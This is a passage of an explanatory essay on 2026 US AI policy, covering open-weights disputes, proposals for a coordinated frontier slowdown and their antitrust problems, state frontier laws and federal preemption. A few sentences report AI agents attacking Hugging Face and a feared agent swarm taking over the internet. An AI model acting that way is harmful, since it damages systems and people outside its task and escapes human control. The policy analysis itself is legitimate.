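Almost every company in the dispute took the side that suited its business. Open models already help Nvidia sell chips. Their users could eventually become Nvidia's main customers, because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by designing their own chips. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. Replit, which builds software tools on other companies' models, wants lower prices, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

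OpenAI's position is the hardest to interpret. Shortly before the letter appeared, both it and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, but OpenAI then signed the letter. It has published an open model of its own, and it had recently been required to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may not want officials deciding which models a company can offer. Signing was also easy, since the letter places no obligations on the companies that sign it.

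Anthropic sells closed models and was preparing to go public. Two of Amodei's three measures, the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation, would slow the competitors that undercut its prices most. He had supported both long before Kimi K3, which is some evidence that he means what he says about national security. But Anthropic has had the same commercial interest for years, which would also explain his early support.

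Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute "a cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and said it was mostly about money. If so, both sides have roughly similar motives, and their arguments have to be judged on their merits. Amodei's case against a ban is sound whether or not he wants to protect his company. The signatories are right that having only a few closed models would leave customers dependent on them, and Amodei's reply barely addresses this.

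The outcome should slightly reassure people who share Andreessen's fears. His theory predicts that bootleggers and Baptists together will win, but if OpenAI and Anthropic were bootleggers asking for protection, they lost. However, they lost to Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google, some of the richest companies in the world. A volunteer project that only small developers cared about would have had much less help.

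### Relying on China for competition

Neither camp's account obviously accounts for a foreign government that helps keep American companies' prices down. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner argue that China does this deliberately. They cite state-affiliated researchers who described a plan to combine cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which means getting foreign users to build so much around Chinese technology that leaving is hard. State funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers survive heavy losses.

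The committees think the drawbacks of relying on Chinese models are starting to appear. Some newer licences require large business customers to negotiate their own agreements with the developer, and Beijing has reportedly considered keeping its best models from users abroad. Beijing couldn't switch off copies that American companies already have. But if the releases stopped, those copies would fall further behind every month, and closed developers would face less pressure to keep their prices low.

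This makes the dependence quite different from dependence on Huawei's equipment or on a closed model. A company using Kimi K3 can keep it, study it and move it to another host, but it can't make Moonshot publish the next version. The committees have a reasonable case for more American open models, but a ban before those exist would mostly increase dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic.

Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI publish American models, but they can stop when it is no longer profitable. Public funding is another option. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. This is much closer than Kimi K3 to what Whittaker means by openness, though libertarians who like the result would have to accept that a government paid for it.

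## The 2026 proposal for AI companies to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, four days after technology companies published their letter defending open weights, employees of the leading AI developers published a letter about slowing AI development. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that the companies slow down together. People in both camps suspected a cartel, a group of competitors who agree not to compete. They disagreed about whether the government would help the cartel or fail to control it.

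### The letter and the essay

The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* warned that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research. AI systems would then do much of the work of building their successors, and progress could become too fast for anyone to control. The letter asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

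The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

An AI company may not slow down even if its staff want it to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better by not cooperating. A company that slows down alone loses customers and investors to the others. American developers and officials also fear that China would take the lead if American companies slowed down.

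Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the letter and argued that companies should slow down now. Since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been improving much faster, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July had also alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

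1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of development.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

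Amodei argued in 2026 that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger from AI, though he did not propose to stop training models. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that by that night the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, as had Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Two days earlier, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had come out against slowing down. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if its customers trained new models less often.

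### Why rivals can't simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But courts condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification, and these usually include agreements between competitors to limit their output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause the same way, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

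To see why the law is so strict, suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on a new model, and each new model only wins back the customers its maker lost to the other's last one. If they agree to skip a year, each saves $10 billion and neither loses customers, while their subscribers pay the same price for an older product. The companies profit even if they made the agreement out of fear for humanity.

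Courts have rejected good intentions as a defence before. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation, damages of three times the proven harm, and lawsuits from state attorneys general even if the federal government doesn't sue.

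Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. Felstead sees little legal risk in a pause if each company decides for itself whether to stop, more if each signs a contract with the same auditor, and the most if the companies sign a formal agreement with one another. The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause reliable are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

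Antitrust law is normally designed to keep competitors in a prisoner's dilemma. Members of a price-fixing cartel are tempted to undercut each other, and customers benefit when they do. Anyone who wants AI companies to slow down together has to argue that here the public would be better off if the companies could trust each other.

### How much permission did they want?

According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Amodei wrote that government mediation would help and that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a much larger request, in which AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Permission to agree on when to release models would give the companies a great deal of power over customers,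 far more than permission to compare notes on dangerous behaviour would.

The companies may not need a waiver for the milder kinds of cooperation. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors were still debating in November whether such cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from the agencies. Felstead opposes a general exemption and prefers a statute that makes developers stop when their models cross certain thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

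Two days after the essay, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or new legislation. The next day, the company's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, but they don't allege that the companies' fears are fake. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

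As Stan describes it, the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. These sources are good evidence that the companies talked, but weaker evidence that they agreed on a speed. Altman, for example, could support the idea of pacing without promising to delay any particular model.

### The argument over a "DMV for AI"

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, had been arguing with Amodei since August. On *All-In*, a podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker repeated a second-hand rumour that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed the claim himself (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

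In a long reply to Baker on X, Amodei denied that one has to choose between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He said that Anthropic tries hard to support rules, such as California's law with its $500 million revenue threshold, that slow down frontier developers and spare smaller ones. The pacing he prefers would limit only the very best models, so it would hurt the leading companies' business and help challengers, including those with open weights.

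He also wrote that AI tends to concentrate power "for reasons that have nothing to do with regulation". He mainly blamed scaling laws, the steady improvement of models with more data and computing power. In his view, open weights help a little but shift some of the power to the owners of the chips.

This is very close to what Meredith Whittaker and the AI Now Institute say, and it contradicts Andreessen's belief that markets prevent monopolies. But the institute wants to separate cloud companies from AI development, while Amodei wants "rules of the road" that constrain companies like his own.

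Sacks answered that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues driving licences in many American states and is known for long queues. He expected the approval process to delay models while Chinese developers faced no such constraint. Sacks said that he and his allies considered frontier AI "too powerful to centralize", whereas Amodei considered it "too powerful to distribute".

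Kahn takes Amodei's side on regulation. He repeats a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, and notes that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He admits that large chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison is limited because a restaurant doesn't need approval for every new dish, and Sacks objects mainly to approval before release. Amodei does support testing frontier models before release, including open models once they get close to the frontier. Developers may well have to wait before releasing models, but this would affect the leading companies first.

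### Sacks's alternative

After the September essay, Sacks told the companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also disputed METR's independence, saying it had close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Patriot Post column by Erick Erickson, quotes both remarks. Erickson says that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column.

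According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, so companies would pay for the harm their products cause. He told Bloomberg that companies have a basic duty to make their products safe and shouldn't demand an antitrust exemption or immunity from lawsuits in return. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that he also called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic in the interview. He would accept transparency and auditing standards if the auditors were truly independent.

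As the Patriot Post column points out, liability grows with what a product does, so it avoids the fixed costs that make compulsory audits harder on start-ups. But liability works poorly for the disasters Amodei fears. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so beyond that point a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. Liability also doesn't remove the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that slows down loses money now and a careless competitor may never face a lawsuit.

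Amodei partly answers the complaint about immunity in his November essay. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that obeying AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that the country needs both legislation and liability. This is evidence of what Anthropic wants, but not of what every company asked for in private.

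By then Amodei's main request had also changed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also pace the most advanced models and set a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. Such a law would largely solve the antitrust problem, as Felstead explained. But under Andreessen's theory of capture, it would make matters worse, because a law can hold a cartel together far better than a private agreement.

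President Trump rejected the plan on different grounds. He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). This should give little reassurance to a libertarian who fears central control.

### What the progressives wanted instead

The critics on the left mostly complained that the government would have too little control over the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, and believes Amodei is sincere. But he objects that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which he considers the current winner of the race, and that the company could abandon any part that got in its way.

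Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks let supervisors in because the government requires it and can fine them heavily. He argues that an evaluator who worked at Anthropic but earned a fifth of what its employees earn would eventually apply for a job there. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

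Karpf is a little unfair to Amodei, who in the same essay asked governments to make evaluators compulsory. But a law requiring companies to admit evaluators doesn't settle who chooses and pays them. In August, Amodei had also supported Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis's idea of a body like FINRA, which the American securities industry funds to police stockbrokers. Such a body can have real powers, but Karpf distrusts this kind of arrangement. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports similar suspicions among analysts and former government evaluators, who told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to want to set the terms of their own safety protocols.

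In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but they don't want the companies to stop talking about safety. They propose a way to structure the talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington", so they see the lack of public leadership as part of the problem.

Tim Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, thinks the two July letters complement each other. He thinks the open-weights letter would spread customisable models through the economy and public life, while the pacing letter could make a few frontier developers indispensable to defining AI's dangers and writing the rules against them. Scott calls the combined result "a two-tier arrangement", with corporate ownership intact in both tiers.

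He is right that neither letter would change who owns the data centres, and companies such as Microsoft and Meta could gain from both. But the pacing letter came from people worried about losing control of AI, and a different owner wouldn't necessarily remove that danger, because a publicly owned laboratory could race against China just as recklessly.

### Two ideas of the government's role

Sacks, Karpf and Scott all object to letting the leading companies write their own rules. Sacks sees the companies as a cartel that needs the government to enforce a slowdown, because they can't force each other to slow down. Karpf thinks the companies can already do much as they like because no public authority oversees them.

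This explains why people with similar complaints want different remedies. Sacks wants companies to restrain themselves under the threat of lawsuits, with some narrow transparency rules. Karpf wants public rules and inspectors the companies can't dismiss. Hanley and Rao would keep antitrust law in force during any talks. Even on METR, Sacks and Karpf agree only superficially. Sacks would accept a private auditor with no ties to the companies, while Karpf doubts that any monitor can stay independent without state backing.

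The two camps come closest on liability. Sacks said he agreed with Lina Khan, who had written that large AI companies must answer for unsafe products and could face civil or even criminal cases. Karpf also cites Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the rules much more aggressively. But Khan's approach needs a strong regulator to bring cases, and Sacks prefers liability because he is suspicious of regulators.

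In autumn 2026 the administration dismissed the exemption as "moat-digging", so on that issue, at least, it did not act on the cartel's behalf. This doesn't refute Sacks, because he had advised the same administration and a later one might decide differently.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

The answer depends mostly on whom the rule slows down. Suppose a leader is four months ahead of a challenger, roughly the gap between the best closed models and open ones, and a slowdown halves the speed of development for a year. The table shows progress in months of work at the pre-slowdown speed, counted from the challenger's starting point.

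| Whom the rule slows | Leader after a year | Challenger after a year | Time the challenger needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 | 12 | 4 months |
| Everybody | 10 | 6 | 8 months |
| Only companies at the frontier, if the challenger does its own research | 10 | 10 | none |
| Only companies at the frontier, if the challenger copies the leader four months later | 10 | 8 | 4 months |

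A rule that halves everyone's speed doubles the leader's head start, because the challenger takes twice as long to cover the same distance. Sacks's charge of a cartel fits this version well. If the rule slows only the frontier, as Amodei wants, an independent challenger catches up after eight months.

Amodei's answer holds only if challengers can pay for their own research and computing, no later government extends the limits to them, and they don't depend on the leader's progress. If they improve partly by distilling the leader's models, they have less to learn from when the leader slows down, and it stays four months ahead.

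Even in Amodei's version, a challenger could catch up with the leaders but not overtake them, because the limit would apply to it once it reached the frontier. A start-up with a much better method would have to wait like everyone else. The leaders would keep their customers and could use chips they had set aside for training to serve more of them. This kind of pacing would probably shrink a technical lead but do little about the advantages in compute and distribution that worry the AI Now Institute.

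The limit also has to cover work inside the companies. If it applied only to releases, the leader could keep developing models at the old speed in private and end the year at 16, six months ahead of the best model it sold. It therefore makes sense for Amodei to want evaluators who can see how companies train their models, and for his critics to care who employs those evaluators.

Amodei has not been entirely consistent about who would gain. In August he wrote that pacing "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs", but in September he wrote that coordination would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant that no leading lab would lose ground to another, but all of them would lose some of their advantage if challengers caught up.

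A voluntary slowdown would also work poorly as a cartel if a large competitor stayed out. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, says that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does not want to join one, although Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter. Meta could take customers from the companies that slowed down. That possibility supports Amodei's claim that challengers would benefit, but it also gives the leading companies a commercial reason to want a law that binds Meta.

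The other obvious challengers are Chinese. If a rule slowed every American company, Sacks could be right that it would both protect the leading American companies and help China. If it slowed only frontier development, he could still worry about China, but his complaint that the rule protects the leaders would mostly fail. Amodei's answer to the worry about China is to keep advanced chips out of the country, and he thinks America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But Chinese developers make most of the popular open models, so his chip controls would hold back many of the challengers that his version of pacing is supposed to help.

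## The contest between state AI laws and federal preemption

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the kind of law Amodei wanted, so the only American statutes written specifically for frontier developers came from states. Congress can preempt these laws, or override them with a federal one, and much of the AI industry has asked it to do so since 2025. Progressives have mostly defended the state laws. Although libertarians distrust central government, most of those who took a side wanted the federal government to override the states.

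### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

California's SB 1047, which divided the leading AI companies in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it, partly because developers might stop publishing weights if the law held them responsible for what other people did with their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill over concerns that it was too broad and would stifle innovation, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. In his veto message, Newsom also objected that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

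The bill's author, Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53 the next year, which mostly requires disclosure. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main requirements apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It also protects employees who report such dangers.

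New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied for changes, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to make it much more like California's.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
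|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Threshold for the main duties | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, outside audit | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
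| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers largely choose their own safety measures. Neither law requires official permission before a release, so neither creates the licensing system that Andreessen warned about in 2023. A $1 million fine is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. Illinois went a little further in July 2026 with a law that requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

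### Do the thresholds spare start-ups?

President Trump's 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, claims that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". This is mostly wrong for the frontier laws. If a rented chip performs 4×10^14 useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run that reaches California's threshold of 10^26 calculations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost around $140 million. Newer chips lower that figure, but few start-ups could pay even a quarter of it. A company that adapts somebody else's model does not count as a frontier developer in California unless it uses that much computing power itself.

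A start-up that crossed the computing threshold would have to publish a short report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. These are light duties for a company that can spend $140 million on a single model.

If anything, the revenue threshold exempts too much. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion before it had sold anything. The company could train the most dangerous model in the world and still avoid the laws' main duties, as could a foreign developer that gives its models away. Although revenue is a reasonable measure of a company's power over its customers, it is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are, which is what these laws address.

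The complaint about start-ups has more force against other state laws. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, on subjects ranging from hiring software to chatbots for children. Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, the order's main example, would have applied to the developer of any system that plays a large part in decisions about jobs, loans or housing. It excused employers with fewer than 50 workers from some duties when they used such a system, but had no similar exemption for small companies that built one. Colorado has since repealed the law, but *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the administration still singled it out when proposing new action against state AI laws in July 2026.

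A $500 million revenue threshold answers the charge that state AI laws burden start-ups, but only for the laws that have one. A start-up that sells hiring software in twenty states can still face twenty different definitions of discrimination, and the threshold in SB 53 does not exempt it from the laws that set them.

### Two failures in Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the moratorium would have preempted every state law aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing". Laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud, would have survived.

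The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* notes that every Democrat and all but one Republican voted to remove it. Opposition to preemption was less complete than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and he knew he would lose.

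Supporters tried again that December by adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Republican leaders dropped it after protests from state lawmakers, parents, unions and religious leaders, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "rushed attempt to sneak preemption through Congress". John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said both sides were "kind of dug in".

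### The December 2025 order

A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025 relies on lawsuits, money and federal agencies:

1. The attorney general sets up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws and identifies those the task force should look at.
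3. States on that list lose access to some federal broadband money. Other agencies consider whether they can withhold grants unless a state promises not to enforce its AI laws while it receives the money.
4. The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission explains when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
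5. White House advisers draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The legal basis for the lawsuits is uncertain. The order argues that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders and so interfere with interstate commerce, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farmers it affected were in other states. A law that makes a company publish a safety plan is probably easier to defend. The threat can still work without a court victory, because a state that depends on federal grants may drop a bill to avoid a dispute.

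The White House advisers' bill must not override state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, or state rules on governments' own use of AI. These exceptions do not bind the task force. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people. Compared with most state AI laws, this ban has little to do with burdens on start-ups. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a transparency bill.

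### Federal bills in 2026

By mid-2026, Congress had moved from debating whether to block state AI laws without a federal replacement to debating what the replacement should be. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had supported the moratorium, while Trahan had wanted stronger oversight. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the rules for frontier models are the most important part of the draft for many companies.

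The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all found reasons to oppose the bill. LawAI advised Congress not to pass it in that form, but thought a bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. This position is useful because it links preemption to the strength of the federal law, and a law that does more can reasonably displace more state law.

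In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier rules separately as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would set a single national standard for catastrophic risk and require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the developer's size. Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, says it covers only "the handful of companies" that spend the most on AI research (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

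A Senate draft from September went furthest. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. None of these proposals had become law by early December. Democrats won control of Congress in November, according to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, so Republicans who want preemption in 2027 will have to offer them something in return.

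### An industry takeover

The progressive camp sees preemption as a way for companies to choose their own lawmaker. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified against the moratorium before a House subcommittee in May 2025. That July, the day before the White House published its AI Action Plan, the institute and more than 90 other groups launched the People's AI Action Plan, a short statement signed by unions, consumer groups and environmental campaigners. The signers accused lobbyists for big technology and oil companies of writing the rules for AI at the expense of workers and families, and demanded a plan that put the public first.

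The statement gives little detail about what those rules should be. It is mainly about who should write them, which is why preemption matters so much to its signatories. State legislatures are one of the few places where a union or a local campaign has recently won anything. A federal law that stopped states from regulating AI would leave only the federal government, which the institute thinks the industry has already captured. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, made a similar claim when he told Semafor that "the AI industry controls this White House".

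The moratorium is good evidence for this view because it would have removed state rules without adding federal ones. Its supporters also twice attached preemption to large bills that Congress was likely to pass for other reasons. The FRONTIER Act is much weaker evidence because it would impose audits that SB 53 does not require. Companies can also lobby state governments, as New York's retreat on the RAISE Act shows.

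Progressives want federal AI law to set a floor, like the federal minimum wage, which states can raise but not lower. Andreessen Horowitz and the White House want it to set a ceiling that no state may exceed. Under a ceiling, a company that persuades Congress to adopt a weak rule would not face a stricter one in any state.

### Rule by a few large states

Libertarian groups and technology investors worry instead about California's legislature, which can set AI policy for people in Texas and Ohio who have no vote in the state. SB 53 applies to any frontier developer that does business in California, and hardly any can give up that market. Following one strict rule everywhere is also simpler than running a separate model for each state. California, New York and Illinois together have only about a fifth of the country's population.

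David Sacks made the legal version of this argument in December 2025, when he was still Trump's chief adviser on AI. He pointed out that a company may develop a model in one state, train it in a second and run it in a third for customers nationwide. He called that interstate commerce, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. Andreessen Horowitz proposed that Congress govern how companies build models and that states punish harmful uses within their borders. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had been recommending a "learning period" moratorium since 2024.

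The New York and California laws are so similar that a company complying with one already meets most of the other's requirements, which weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. But the similarity strengthens the complaint that California governs everyone, since New York's governor changed her state's law to resemble California's.

Under Sacks's preferred solution, some people would still live under rules they never chose. California voters elected legislators who wanted SB 53, and a federal ceiling would overrule them. Everyone can vote for Congress, which is a real advantage over state legislation, but voters do not elect a task force of federal lawyers.

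### The federalist objection

Many Americans on the right think states should make most of their own laws. In June 2025, 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop the moratorium, and Florida's Ron DeSantis later called preemption a subsidy to big technology companies. Most of these objectors are conservatives who want states to regulate AI, for example to protect children, rather than libertarians who want less regulation.

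There is a good libertarian case for leaving AI regulation to the states, though. Hayek's argument against central planning applies to legislators too. If fifty states try different rules, people can see which ones work, and a bad state rule does less damage than a bad federal one, which affects everyone at once. Libertarians normally add that people and companies can leave a badly run state.

That last point explains why so many libertarians make an exception for AI. A factory can escape California's rules by moving to Nevada, but an AI company cannot, because the rules still apply if it has customers in California. When companies can't escape rules by moving, states stop competing for them and the strictest large state's rules prevail. This is a fair reply, but it applies only to state laws that reach across borders, not to laws that restrict what a state's own landlords or police do with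 AI.

Libertarians also take a risk in asking for a single federal rule. They may get a "minimally burdensome" standard from one president and a licensing agency from the next, with no state able to set different rules. The Senate's September draft would have combined preemption with a federal power to block models, which is close to the government-protected cartel Andreessen warned about.

### A fight over one seat in Manhattan

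Both sides of the industry have spent heavily on elections. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising if it does not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC devoted to AI, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its purpose as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them.

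Its main opponent, Public First, favours stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei personally gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money was spent on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because funding a group's other work frees more of its remaining money for campaigns. Neither network belongs to the progressive camp, which has far less money. Meta has also put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PACs for races in the states, where the disputed laws originate.

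Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, and it probably made many other politicians reluctant to oppose the industry, according to The Argument, an online magazine.

The equivalent target for AI was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him when he ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the US House. The group said it supported regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Groups that favour safety rules then spent even more to support him. Sledge uses official filings to put the two networks' total at $21.3 million, while Rogelberg counts $27 million, including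 $19 million for Bores. The higher figure apparently includes other pro-safety groups.

On 23 June 2026 Bores finished second to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Leading the Future had spent $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress, but Lasher also supported the RAISE Act, which he had co-sponsored, and a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech he told both AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

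### What the money bought

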